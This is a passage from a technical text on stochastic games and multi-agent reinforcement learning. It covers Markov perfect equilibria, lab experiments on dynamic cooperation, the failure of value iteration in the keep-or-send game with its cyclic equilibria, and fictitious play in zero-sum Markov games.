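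Several arguments for stationary equilibrium are practical. Dynamic games often have a very large number of equilibria, and restricting attention to Markov policies rules out many of them, so the model gives sharper predictions. The model also has fewer parameters to estimate from data and is easier to simulate.

They also give three arguments of principle for Markov policies. First, these policies are the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, since they leave out "bootstrapping", in which players react to something only because the others react to it. Second, players who follow them behave the same way in two situations that offer the same choices and payoffs, whatever happened before. Third, minor causes should have minor effects, so a past event that does not affect future payoffs should not change behaviour.

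Ariel Rubinstein objected to the claim of simplicity with an example of two people bargaining over a surplus. Suppose player 1's stationary policy is to demand 50% in every round, but player 1 has demanded 60% for 17 rounds. In a stationary equilibrium, player 2 must still expect a demand of 50% in the next round, which is hard to defend because anyone would have noticed the pattern by then. Maskin and Tirole reply that Rubinstein is describing a game in which players are unsure of each other's preferences, and that the version of their concept for such games does let beliefs change. The objection matters less for learning, because a learner that uses fictitious play revises its beliefs after each of the 17 demands, and stationarity describes only the point at which the revisions stop.

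The definition depends sharply on whether an event affects payoffs at all. Suppose each past defection in a repeated game lowered the payoff from joint cooperation by a millionth of a unit in every later round and left the other payoffs unchanged. Histories with and without a defection would then belong to different groups, so a farmer who punished an old defection forever would be using a Markov policy. Maskin and Tirole respond that only the equilibria close to a Markov equilibrium of the original game deserve attention. They prove that, except in special cases, a slightly altered game has such equilibria.

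Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris defend Markov equilibria in another way. An equilibrium is purifiable if it approximately survives when each player's payoffs include small random shocks that only that player sees. In games with at most one long-run player, all purifiable equilibria are Markov. The result doesn't cover the two farmers, because both stay in the game and care about its future.

### What stationary policies cannot do

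The drawback of the restriction is clearest when the pasture is always Rich, so the farmers play the same game every round, with payoffs of 3, 4, 1 and 2. Mutual defection is then the only stationary equilibrium, whatever the value of γ.

A grim trigger does better. Each farmer cooperates until somebody defects, and after that defects forever. A farmer who keeps cooperating collects 3/(1 − γ), while one who defects collects 4 now and 2 in every later round, which adds up to 4 + 2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

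3 ≥ 4(1 − γ) + 2γ,

which means γ ≥ 1/2. At γ = 0.8 the comparison is 15 against 12, and the stationary equilibrium gives each farmer only 10. The threat is credible, since mutual defection is itself an equilibrium once it starts, so the grim trigger is subgame-perfect.

In the original pasture, memory adds much less. Mutual cooperation is already a stationary equilibrium once γ reaches 2/7 (about 0.286), and a grim trigger lowers that threshold only to about 0.266. Most of a defector's possible loss comes from the pasture turning Poor, so the neighbour's retaliation adds little.

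The grim trigger is one of a vast number of equilibria with memory. A player's security level is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can. By the folk theorem, any average payoffs per round that the players can produce and that give each player more than its security level are the payoffs of some subgame-perfect equilibrium, if the players are patient enough. With three or more players, the theorem also needs a condition that allows the others to punish one player without harming themselves equally.

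In the repeated farmers' game, each farmer's security level is 2. The farmers could agree to both cooperate in three rounds out of five and, in the other two, to have A defect while B cooperates. A then averages 3.4 and B averages 2.2, and sufficiently patient farmers can sustain this as an equilibrium. They can also sustain the same agreement with the roles swapped, or payoffs barely above 2 for both.

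Prajit Dutta extended the folk theorem to stochastic games in 1995. His main conditions are that the long-run average payoffs the players can reach and their long-run security levels do not depend on the starting state. The pasture satisfies both because it always recovers from Poor eventually. If the neighbour always defects, the pasture is Rich in only one round out of three on average, which makes the security level 2/3. Any attainable averages above 2/3 are therefore equilibrium payoffs for patient farmers. Later work extends the result to players who see only noisy public signals of each other's actions, as long as play keeps returning to every state.

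For someone who wants to predict behaviour, having so many equilibria is nearly as bad as having none. Learners have the difficulty that equilibrium play does not reveal the threats that support it. Two farmers with grim triggers cooperate in every round, and so do two farmers who would cooperate whatever happened. An observer cannot tell the two pairs apart, yet in the repeated game a farmer gains by exploiting a neighbour who always cooperates, but not one with a grim trigger. The only way to find out which kind of neighbour he has is to defect, and a single defection against a grim trigger ends cooperation for good.

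### Games without a stationary equilibrium

The theorem of Fink and Takahashi requires discounting. *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (1997), by János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and Koos Vrieze, describes a three-player game without discounting, in which each player wants to maximise its long-run average payoff. In every round, each player either waits or quits. While all three wait, they receive 0 and the game continues. Once anyone quits, the payoffs stay the same forever. If one player quits alone, the quitter gets 1, the next player in the circle (1, 2, 3, then back to 1) gets 3, and the remaining player gets 0. If players 1 and 2 quit together, players 1, 2 and 3 get 1, 0 and 1, and the payoffs for the other pairs follow the same circle. If all three quit, everyone gets 0.

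We can rule out stationary equilibria case by case.

- If nobody ever quits, everyone gets 0, and any player could get 1 by quitting.
- If only player 1 ever quits, player 3 gets 0 but could get 1 by quitting too.
- If only players 1 and 2 ever quit, player 1 gets 1 by quitting and 0 by leaving it to player 2, so player 1 quits at once. Player 2 would then rather wait and collect 3, so the two cannot both be quitting.
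- If player 1 quits with certainty, player 2 waits and player 3 quits. Player 1 then gets 0 and would get 3 by waiting.
- If all three quit with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, each must be indifferent between quitting and waiting. For player 1 this is possible only if player 3 quits less often than player 2. Going round the circle, player 1 must quit less often than player 3, and player 2 less often than player 1. All three cannot be true.

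The remaining cases follow by relabeling. The game does have an equilibrium in time-dependent Markov policies. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 in the first round, player 2 in the second and player 3 in the third, and then the cycle repeats. The expected payoffs are 1, 2 and 1.

This game violates the continuity condition in the existence proof. If player 1 alone quits with any positive probability, the game eventually ends with payoffs of 1, 3 and 0, but if that probability is 0, everyone gets 0. With discounting, a very small quitting probability gives payoffs close to 0, so a stationary equilibrium exists. At γ = 0.9, each player quits with probability about 0.074 per round in one such equilibrium, and at γ = 0.99 the probability is about 0.0096. It shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, but never quitting is not an equilibrium of the undiscounted game.

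Discounted games can also lack a stationary equilibrium if they have a continuum of states, such as every point on a line. Countably many states do not cause this problem because, as Sorin shows, the equilibria of larger and larger finite games lead to an equilibrium of the full game. Yehuda Levy gave two examples with a continuum of states in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* (2013), both with finitely many players and actions. In the first, the players' actions determine the next state with no randomness, and the game lacks even an approximate stationary equilibrium. The second was meant to show that the problem persists under the smoother, random transitions that economists often assume. It contained an error, and Levy and Andrew McLennan published a replacement in 2015.

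A stationary equilibrium always exists in the finite discounted games that most learning theorists study. The objection that real players might not play one is harder to answer.

### Do people play Markov perfect equilibria?

Vespa and Wilson (2017), in *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, tested this with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma with a Low and a High state, starting in Low. The state rose to High only if both cooperated, and fell back only if both defected. In Low, joint cooperation paid each player 100 cents and joint defection 60. In High, joint cooperation paid each player 200 and joint defection 190, while a lone defector got 280 and the other player got 130. Each game had a 25% chance of ending after every round, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.75 for players who maximise expected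 payoffs. Each student played 15 games with randomly chosen partners.

The game has one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium in which players don't randomise. They cooperate in Low and defect in High, so the state alternates between the two and each player averages about 139 cents per round. Cooperating in High is not part of a stationary equilibrium, because a lone defector gains 80 cents and the state stays High. If players punish defections, they can sustain permanent cooperation and average 175 cents.

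Vespa and Wilson then estimated which mixture of strategies best explained the students' choices. The Markov equilibrium made up slightly more than a fifth of the mixture. Strategies that keep the game in High by cooperating with each other made up over 60%, and most of those punish or copy defections. Even so, by the last five games students cooperated in High only a little more than half the time.

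People moved towards Markov play in two sets of variations. When the state changed at random instead of in response to the players' actions, cooperation fell substantially. When a player's action no longer affected the other player's immediate payoff, equilibrium Markov play became more common and punishment strategies became less common.

In *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games* (Vespa and Wilson, 2019), 252 students played versions of the game in which defecting in both states is the only Markov perfect equilibrium. The state either responded to the players, changed at random, or stayed fixed throughout each game. In the difficult version, a lone defector in High earned 50 cents more than in the easy version, and the other player earned 50 cents less. The table shows the share of cooperative choices in the last five games.

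| How the state changes | Easy version | Difficult version |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the players | 63% | 61% |
| Changes at random | 56% | 38% |
| Stays fixed | 60% | 35% |

The Markov prediction is no cooperation in any of the six cells. Equilibria with memory fit the pattern better. In the easy version, they can support full cooperation under all three rules. In the difficult version, they can do so only when the state responds to the players, which is also the only rule under which the higher temptation made almost no difference. But the students fell well short of full cooperation even where an equilibrium can support it.

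The fixed-state games show that past experience also matters. The Low game was identical in the easy and difficult versions, but students cooperated 64% of the time in the easy version and 46% in the difficult one. The gap appeared only as they gained experience with the High game. People seem to carry lessons from one game into another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they ignore any history that doesn't affect current payoffs.

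Markov equilibria have predicted behaviour better in games with many states. In *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016), groups built up a durable public good. In one version members could take back what the group had accumulated, and in the other they could only add to it. As the Markov equilibrium predicts, groups accumulated less when members could take contributions back, and in both versions they built up the good too slowly and ended with too little. But they accumulated more than the equilibrium amount, and some of their choices depended on past behaviour.

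Vespa and Wilson cite this experiment among several with large numbers of states in which Markov equilibria approximate behaviour well. One possible reason is that players can easily agree on a rule such as "cooperate until somebody defects" without talking when there are two states and two actions, but find it much harder when each can choose any contribution at any level of the public good. But the experiments also differ in payoffs and in how players affect each other, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of states.

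## A two-state game in which value iteration misses the equilibrium

Value iteration repeatedly applies Shapley's operator, which solves each state's auxiliary game and updates the values. In the 1990s computer scientists began to build learning rules on it. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) introduced one called minimax-Q. The player keeps an estimated Q-value for every state and pair of actions. After each round it moves the estimate for the state and actions that just occurred part of the way towards the payoff it received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. It then solves the auxiliary game of the state it just left to revise that state's value. The player has to see the opponent's actions, but it doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

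Littman tried the rule on a soccer game played on a grid of 20 squares, where a good defender can block any predictable attack forever. He froze the learned policies and trained a new challenger against each. Two minimax-Q policies still won 35% and 37.5% of their games. Two policies from ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's actions and learns deterministic policies, won none.

Later algorithms replaced the zero-sum solution of the auxiliary game with other equilibria. Nash-Q (Hu and Wellman, 2003, *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*) uses a Nash equilibrium. Correlated-Q (Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall, 2003) uses a correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over actions in which no player, once told its recommended action, gains by deviating from it. Both rules need a way to choose when there are several equilibria. The utilitarian version of correlated-Q, for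 example, takes the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

Value iteration works in zero-sum games because, as the previous section showed, each pass brings the estimates closer to the true values. A player can then compute its policy directly from the Q-values, choosing any mixed action that is optimal in the auxiliary game. Neither property carries over to general-sum games.

Hu and Wellman's first convergence proof (1998) relied on a lemma that the Nash-Q update also brings estimates closer together. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling, 2000) gave a counterexample to the lemma. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises the strong conditions of the surviving theorem. Either every auxiliary game that comes up during learning has an action profile that gives all players their highest payoff, or every one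 has an equilibrium at which no player suffers when another departs from it. In both cases, the learners must always update at that equilibrium. Hu and Wellman found that the rule can converge without these conditions. It always converged in one of their two grid games, but sometimes failed in the other, which has three different sets of equilibrium Q-values.

### Keep or send

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, showed that choosing among equilibria is not the only difficulty. Their example has two states. Only Player 1 has a choice in state 1, and only Player 2 has a choice in state 2. The player with the choice either keeps the move or sends it to the other player. The discount factor γ is 3/4.

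| State | Mover's action | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each player likes the other's state. Player 1 earns most when Player 2 holds the move, and Player 2 earns most when Player 1 sends it over. Write a pair of unmixed policies as keep/send, with Player 1's action first. All four pairs invite a deviation:

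- Under keep/keep, Player 1 gets 1 forever, which is worth 4. Sending once brings 3 in every later round, which is worth ¾ × 12 = 9, so Player 1 sends.
- Under send/keep, Player 2 gets 4 from state 2 by keeping forever. Sending leads to state 1, which is worth 3 + ¾ × 4 = 6 to Player 2. That makes sending worth 4.5, so Player 2 sends.
- Under send/send, Player 1 never earns anything, so Player 1 keeps.
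- Under keep/send, Player 2 never earns anything, so Player 2 keeps, and we are back at the first pair.

Zinkevich and colleagues call such games NoSDE games, pronounced "nasty", because they have no stationary deterministic equilibrium. The only stationary equilibrium of this game is mixed, which is odd because the players take turns and each knows what the other has done. Players usually randomise to avoid being predictable when they move at the same time, and Littman had pointed out that zero-sum games with alternating turns always have an optimal deterministic policy.

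We can find it from two indifference conditions. Suppose Player 1 sends with probability p and Player 2 with probability q. If Player 1 is willing to mix, keeping is as good as sending, so state 1 is worth what Player 1 gets by keeping forever, which is 4. Sending must also be worth 4, so ¾ of the value of state 2 to Player 1 is 4, and that value is 16/3. In state 2, Player 1 gets 3 + ¾ × 16/3 = 7 if Player 2 keeps and ¾ × 4 = 3 if Player 2 sends. Therefore

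7(1 − q) + 3q = 16/3, which gives q = 5/12.

Player 2 can also get 4 by keeping forever, so state 1 must be worth 16/3 to Player 2. There, Player 2 gets 3 + ¾ × 4 = 6 if Player 1 sends and ¾ × 16/3 = 4 if Player 1 keeps, so

6p + 4(1 − p) = 16/3, which gives p = 2/3.

No other stationary equilibrium exists. If one player doesn't mix, the other has a single best reply, which is also unmixed, and we have already ruled out all four unmixed pairs.

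Each player's probability in this equilibrium is the one that makes the other player indifferent. Player 2 gets 4 in state 2 however often it sends, but it must send with probability 5/12 to make Player 1 indifferent.

### Seven passes by hand

Value iteration starts with every state worth 0 to both players. Only one player has a choice in each state, so solving an auxiliary game means picking that player's better action. No ties occur, so every rule for selecting an equilibrium, including those of Nash-Q and correlated-Q, gives the same action.

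In the first pass, both players compare a payoff of 1 for keeping with 0 for sending, and both keep. State 1 is now worth 1 to Player 1 and 0 to Player 2, and state 2 is worth 3 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 2. In the second pass, Player 1 gets 1 + ¾ × 1 = 1.75 by keeping and ¾ × 3 = 2.25 by sending, and therefore sends. The table shows each mover's Q-values in the first seven passes.

| Pass | Player 1 keeps | Player 1 sends | Player 2 keeps | Player 2 sends | Chosen pair |
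|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | keep/keep |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.00 | send/keep |
| 3 | 2.69 | 3.94 | 2.31 | 2.81 | send/send |
| 4 | 3.95 | 1.27 | 3.11 | 3.23 | keep/send |
| 5 | 3.96 | 2.21 | 3.43 | 2.43 | keep/keep |
| 6 | 3.97 | 3.91 | 3.57 | 1.82 | keep/keep |
| 7 | 3.98 | 5.18 | 3.68 | 1.36 | send/keep |

The players repeat the same cycle of deviations, except that they stay at keep/keep for one extra pass because the value of state 2 to Player 1 takes time to recover.

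The loop never ends because the mover's choice depends only on the difference between the two states' values to that player, and that difference repeats. After any pass in which the players choose send/keep, both states lead to state 2, so their values differ only by the stage payoffs. Whatever the earlier estimates were, state 2 is worth 3 more than state 1 to Player 1, and state 1 is worth 2 more than state 2 to Player 2. The players choose send/keep in passes 2 and 7, so both passes produce the same differences and are followed by the same five choices.

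Averaging over the loop doesn't recover the equilibrium, because Player 1 sends in two passes out of five, well short of 2/3. Player 1's value for state 1 ends up moving between about 5.2 and 6.8 and never returns to its equilibrium value of 4.

### The same Q-values in a different game

Perhaps a better algorithm could find the right Q-values. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that even this would not be enough. At the equilibrium the Q-values are:

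| | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, Player 1 keeps | 4 | 4 |
| State 1, Player 1 sends | 4 | 6 |
| State 2, Player 2 keeps | 7 | 4 |
| State 2, Player 2 sends | 3 | 4 |

Each player has two equal Q-values in the state where it moves. Any probability of sending is therefore optimal for Player 2 given these Q-values, so an algorithm that computes policies from them alone cannot single out 5/12.

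A slight change to the game, following an example in Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich's *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (2005), shows that the number is missing. Player 1 now gets 1 more when Player 1 sends, and also when Player 2 keeps. Keeping forever is still worth 4 to Player 1. Sending now gives Player 1 an immediate payoff of 1, so state 2 has to be worth 4, instead of 16/3, for sending to be worth 4 as well. Player 1's Q-value when Player 2 keeps is then 4 + ¾ × 4 = 7, and neither it nor any other entry in the table has changed. But Player 2's probability of sending, q, now has to satisfy 7(1 − q) + 3q = 4, so q is 3/4.

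Two games share the same table of Q-values, but Player 2 must send with probability 5/12 in one and 3/4 in the other. No procedure that uses only the table can find the equilibrium in both. Adding any amount between −1 and 7/4 also leaves the table unchanged, so infinitely many games share it. By the general theorem, for every NoSDE game there is another game with the same equilibrium Q-values but a different equilibrium.

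This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, because when the mover is indifferent between two actions, the opponent is too. Here Player 2 is indifferent in state 2, but Player 1 gets either 7 or 3 depending on Player 2's action. How often Player 2 sends therefore determines what state 2 is worth to Player 1, and so whether Player 1 wants to send the move there.

### Reading the loop as an equilibrium

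Zinkevich and colleagues proposed treating the loop itself as the solution. A cyclic policy is a Markov policy in which the players follow a list of stationary policies in order, one per round, and then repeat the list. It is a cyclic equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating at any point in the cycle. The three-player quitting game in the previous section has an equilibrium of this kind.

Each pass of value iteration assumes that the previous pass's actions will be played next, so the players have to run through the loop backwards. In the keep/send game this gives the schedule send/keep, keep/keep, keep/keep, keep/send, send/send, with Player 1's action listed first. Play soon settles into a pattern where Player 2 keeps the move for three rounds and sends it in the fourth, and Player 1 sends it back in the fifth. Player 2 gives up the move to get the reward of 3 that comes when Player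 1 sends it back. Giving it up earlier would gain nothing, since Player 1 would keep it until the fifth round. Player 1 sends it back to get a reward of 3 in each of the next three rounds.

Over the five rounds, Player 1 averages 1.8 and Player 2 averages 1.2. In the stationary equilibrium, the long-run averages are about 1.21 and 1.13, so both players do better with the cycle.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that value iteration with the utilitarian rule yields a cyclic equilibrium after finitely many passes in every NoSDE game, whatever the starting values. In other games, if the values after some pass are within ε of the values k passes earlier, the last k policies form a cycle that no player can improve on by more than εγ/(1 − γᵏ).

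The drawback is that cycles can be very long. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, a set of slides by Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006), describes a game in which players A and B take turns, and each can either pass or quit, which ends the game. A gets 1 by quitting and 2 if B quits, while B loses 1 by quitting and 2 if A quits. The cycle has four stages at γ = 2/3, eight at γ = 0.9, and 693,149 at γ = 0.999999. The last figure is about the number of rounds it takes for a payoff to lose half its weight, which is how long A is willing to wait for B to quit.

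All the players must also agree on which stage of the cycle they are in. Zinkevich and colleagues imagine a referee with a clock, but players who learn separately have no referee. A player who starts the schedule a round late is no longer playing an equilibrium.

### How often random games do this

The keep/send game was designed to make value iteration fail, so Zinkevich and colleagues also tested the algorithm on random games. In the first set, two players took turns, and each game had 2 to 5 states and 2 to 10 actions for the player whose turn it was. The researchers generated 1,000 games for each combination of state and action counts, with whole-number payoffs between 0 and 99, random deterministic transitions and γ = 0.75, and ran 1,000 passes of value iteration on each game.

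In some of these games, value iteration did not settle on a stationary equilibrium. Of those, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the other 52% had one that value iteration missed. NoSDE-like games made up at most 5% of any batch, so they are uncommon but not extremely rare. In 99.99% of all the games, value iteration settled into a cycle of length 100 or less, counting a stationary policy as a cycle of length 1.

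In the second set of games, both players moved at once, and each had two or three actions in every state. Failures became more common as the number of states grew, because a loop in a few states is enough to prevent a stationary equilibrium from being reached. With 10 states and three actions, all eight versions of value iteration failed to reach a stationary equilibrium on 26% of the games. The utilitarian rule still found a cyclic correlated equilibrium about 99% of the time.

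These are small games with deterministic transitions, and nobody has proved that the pattern is general. The 2005 slides left open whether value iteration always leads to a cyclic equilibrium in general-sum games.

### Ways out

Zinkevich and colleagues noted in a footnote that a learner might avoid the problem by storing state values as well as Q-values. This works in the keep/send game. If Player 1's value for state 2 is 16/3 and its Q-values there are 7 when Player 2 keeps and 3 when Player 2 sends, Player 2 must be sending with probability 5/12. A learner that stores only Q-values can also recover the value of state 2 if it remembers the stage payoffs. Sending from state 1 gives Player 1 no immediate payoff and has a Q-value of 4, so with a discount factor of ¾, state 2 must be worth 4 ÷ ¾ = 16/3.

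This helps only a learner that already has the correct values. Value iteration computes each state's value from the policy it has just chosen, and in this game that policy is never mixed, so the stored values would cycle along with everything else. The footnote did not include an algorithm that used both tables, and the three did not pursue the idea.

Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2020), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, came closer by deriving each player's policy from accumulated regrets instead of from the latest Q-values. In each state, each player ran a learning rule whose regret vanishes, using the current Q-values as payoffs, and they updated the Q-values using both players' current policies. They tried six such rules on the keep/send game. The average Q-values approached the equilibrium ones under all six, but only two rules led Player 1 to send with probability 2/3. The other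 four produced the wrong policy despite having the right Q-values, as the theorem about shared tables would lead one to expect.

The two successful rules were also the only ones whose current policies settled instead of cycling. One of them gives extra weight to the most recent payoffs, and its current policy settled only when the latest payoff counted at least three times, although in theory two is enough for repeated games. Kash and colleagues knew of no earlier algorithm that had reached the stationary equilibrium of a NoSDE game. Their evidence comes from a simulation, and their convergence theorems cover single-player problems and some extensions but not Markov games. Each player could see the other's current policy, so this was not independent learning.

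Another approach is to look for a different kind of equilibrium. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) assumes players who are risk-averse and who choose better actions more often without always choosing the best one. In the keep/send game, a tiny change in value can switch Player 2 from always keeping to always sending. With these players, small changes in the Q-values produce only small changes in behaviour. If the players are sufficiently risk-averse and random, and γ is low enough for their levels of both, each pass brings any two sets of estimates closer together, and a form of Q-learning converges. The result is an equilibrium among these players, which is usually not a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

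Leader-follower equilibria seem another natural target, because one player commits first and the other responds, which often removes the need to choose among equilibria. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, bound the error of value iteration with this target. The bound has a term that shrinks with every pass and a constant term, 3ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how much one player's choice can change the other's Q-value. When γ is 3/4, the constant is 12ε. Since they scale payoffs so that Q-values never differ by more than 8, the bound is then informative only when ε is below 2/3.

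Having one player lead and the other follow makes no difference in the keep/send game, because only one player has a choice in each state. The procedure still repeats the same cycle. Jeong and Lee's theorem is about the distance to a pure-strategy equilibrium, which this game doesn't have.

A fast general method for finding stationary equilibria would be surprising, because Garrido-Merchán lists the problem as PPAD-hard even for approximate equilibria in two-player turn-based games. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman says he is not sure that general-sum games can be meaningfully solved.

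## Fictitious play in zero-sum Markov games

Minimax-Q requires players to know that the game is zero-sum, because they solve for its value after every round. In fictitious play, each player only responds to what it has seen the other do, so it doesn't need to know this. *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar, 2020) extends fictitious play to Markov games and proves that the players' beliefs converge to a stationary equilibrium in every discounted two-player zero-sum game, provided that play keeps returning to every state.

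### The rule

For every state, a player keeps a belief about the mixed action the opponent uses there, and an estimated Q-value for every action profile. In the basic version the player knows its own stage payoffs and the transition probabilities. When play reaches state s, the player does three things:

1. It plays a best response to its belief b(s) in the auxiliary game formed by its own Q-values.
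2. It sees the opponent's action a′ and moves its belief towards it: b(s) ← b(s) + α [a′ − b(s)].
3. It moves every Q-value in s towards a new target: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + β [r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) v(s') − Q(s,a)].

Here v(s') is the player's highest expected value over its actions in s', given its Q-values and belief there. The weights α and β shrink as the number of visits to s grows. The estimates for all other states do not change. With a single state, the rule eventually becomes ordinary fictitious play.

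The thief and guard game from the discussion of Shapley's operator is a good test. Suppose that a caught thief now goes to jail instead of ending the game. Both players get 0 while the thief is in jail, and the thief gets out each night with probability 1/2. With γ = 0.8, the thief's equilibrium value is 2.43 when free and 1.62 in jail, and the guard's values are the negatives of these.

Both players start with the stage payoffs as their Q-values, and each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either store. The thief expects 1.5 from the richer store and 0.5 from the poorer one, so the thief tries the richer one. The guard expects to lose 0.5 by watching the richer store and 1.5 by watching the poorer one, so the guard also chooses the richer store, and the thief goes to jail on the first night.

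### Why the repeated-game proof fails

Robinson's theorem applies to one fixed table, but here the table changes while the players are learning. In equilibrium, the thief tries the richer store 25% of the time under the starting table and 31% under the final one. Some of the thief's choices that the guard has counted are therefore replies to an outdated table. Changes also spread between states, because a thief who revises the value of jail also revises the table for free nights.

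The players' tables also stop being negatives of each other. The thief values freedom at 1.5 and the guard values it at −0.5, so their values sum to 1 instead of 0. If the first update has full weight, the thief's Q-value for robbing the richer store unwatched becomes 3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 4.2, and the guard's becomes −3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −3.4. The true game is zero-sum, but the players are now learning in an auxiliary game that is not, where fictitious play has no general guarantee of convergence.

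Shapley's argument doesn't help either. It relies on a table's value depending only on the table, so that similar tables have similar values. The players here use the best payoff against a belief, which depends on the belief too. The starting table is worth 1.5 to a thief who expects the guard at the richer store half the time, and 0.75 to one who expects the guard there three quarters of the time. Since estimates can differ this much even when the tables are identical, an update built on them need not bring estimates closer together.

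### Slow values and fast beliefs

The remedy is to update the Q-values more slowly than the beliefs. Sayin and colleagues require the belief weight α and the Q-value weight β to shrink to zero, but slowly enough that each adds up to infinity over time, so that the players can always recover from a bad start. They also require β/α to go to zero. In their simulation, α was 1/(1+c)^0.51 and β was 1/(1+c) after c earlier visits, so a new observation has about ten times as much weight in the belief as in the Q-values after 100 visits, and about ninety times as much after 10,000.

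The Q-values then barely change while the beliefs adjust, so the beliefs have almost finished adjusting before the Q-values change much. Ozdaglar and colleagues compare this to an assumption in evolutionary game theory that people's choices change faster than their preferences.

This deals with the moving table, but the two players' tables may still not sum to zero. Sayin and colleagues handle that by tracking how far the tables are from zero-sum. Let M be the largest absolute value of the sum of the two players' Q-values in any cell. After the first update in the example, M is 0.8.

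**Beliefs.** Freeze both tables in one state and let h be the sum of the payoffs that the two players expect from their best responses. At the start of the example, h is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. In a zero-sum table, h is never negative and is zero only in equilibrium. Christopher Harris showed in 1998 that in a continuous-time version of fictitious play it falls at a rate equal to its own size. When the tables don't sum to zero,

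dh/dt = −h + (the sum of the Q-values at the two best responses).

The last term is at most M, so h falls whenever it is above M. Sayin and colleagues turned this into a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can only fall until it reaches zero. Their function is max(h − λM, 0), with λ slightly above 1. Because λ is above 1, h is still strictly falling when it equals λM, so it cannot rise above λM again. With λ = 1.1 and M = 0.8, h ends up at 0.88 or less. Also, h cannot go below −M, because a best response earns at least as much as the player's average play.

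Adding the two players' Q-value updates cancels their stage payoffs, so the sum in each cell moves towards γ times the average of h over the next states. Since h is at most λM in size, this target is at most λγM in size, which is 0.88M when γ = 0.8 and λ = 1.1. Once the players have updated every state often enough, the largest sum falls to about 88% of what it was, and the same argument then applies to the smaller M. The largest sum is about 28% of its original size after ten such rounds and less than 0.2% after fifty.

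This is why λ has to be below 1/γ, which is 1.25 here. With λ = 1.3 the factor would be 1.04, and the bound would allow the sums to grow. A suitable λ exists whenever γ is below 1, though at γ = 0.99 it has to lie between 1 and about 1.01.

Once the sums vanish, the value of the game lies between the two players' estimates. The starting table is worth 0.75 to the thief, between the 1.5 the thief expects to gain and the 0.5 the guard expects to lose. As h and M go to zero, the gap between the estimates shrinks to zero, and the best payoff against a belief approaches the game's value. The update is then Shapley's operator with an error that goes to zero, and his contraction argument completes the proof.

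It is essential that the players' stage payoffs sum to zero. If they sum to as much as d in some cell, Sayin and colleagues can only show that each player's Q-values end up within d(1+γ)/(γ(1−γ)²) of those of the zero-sum game built from that player's own payoffs. At γ = 0.8 this bound is about 56d, so it allows an error of 0.56 when d = 0.01.

As in repeated games, only the beliefs converge, while the players themselves keep choosing unmixed actions.

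### Returning to every state

The original thief game violates the assumption that play visits every state infinitely often, because the game ends with the first capture. The version with a jail could also violate it if the players never chose the same store again. If a passing patrol also caught the thief one night in a hundred, whatever the two players did, play would visit both states infinitely often.

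Ozdaglar and colleagues make the same distinction. The assumption holds if play can get from any state to any other whatever the players do. If it can do so only under some sequences of actions, the assumption may fail, because the players may never choose those sequences. The assumption holds again if players occasionally act at random, because every sequence of actions then has some chance of occurring.

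Even if every state is visited infinitely often, a simple calculation suggests that learning can take very long. Suppose the beliefs keep up perfectly and every Q-value is too high by the same amount. The target for each update is then too high by γ times that amount, so an update with weight 1/(c+1) removes a fraction (1 − γ)/(c+1) of the error. Over many visits, the error shrinks like c^−(1−γ). Halving the error takes 32 times as many visits at γ = 0.8 and 1,024 times as many at γ = 0.9.

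Some of this comes from the choice of weights. After 100,000 visits at γ = 0.8, the weight 1/(c+1) leaves about 9% of the initial error, but 1/(c+1)^0.8 leaves about 0.01%. The theorem allows either, as long as the belief weights shrink more slowly than the weight chosen.

Learning at a state depends on the number of visits to it, not the total number of rounds. If play reaches a state once in a hundred rounds, 100,000 visits take ten million rounds. This also delays learning at other states, because their Q-values include that state's value. A player who knew the transition probabilities could recalculate a state's value without visiting it, but this rule doesn't do so, and the player's belief about how the opponent plays there could not improve without visits.

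### Players who know less

Sayin and colleagues also cover the model-free setting, in which players see the opponent's actions but don't know the game in advance. Each player can update only the Q-value of the action profile that just occurred, using the payoff it received and the estimated value of the next state. It has to try random actions with some probability ε, or it would never learn about the other profiles.

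This makes the feedback much sparser. In their simulation, with three states and four actions per player, ε was 0.02. If each player would choose their action in a profile only when exploring at random, that profile comes up once in 40,000 visits to the state on average. The estimates still approached the equilibrium values, but more slowly and with more noise than when the players knew the game.

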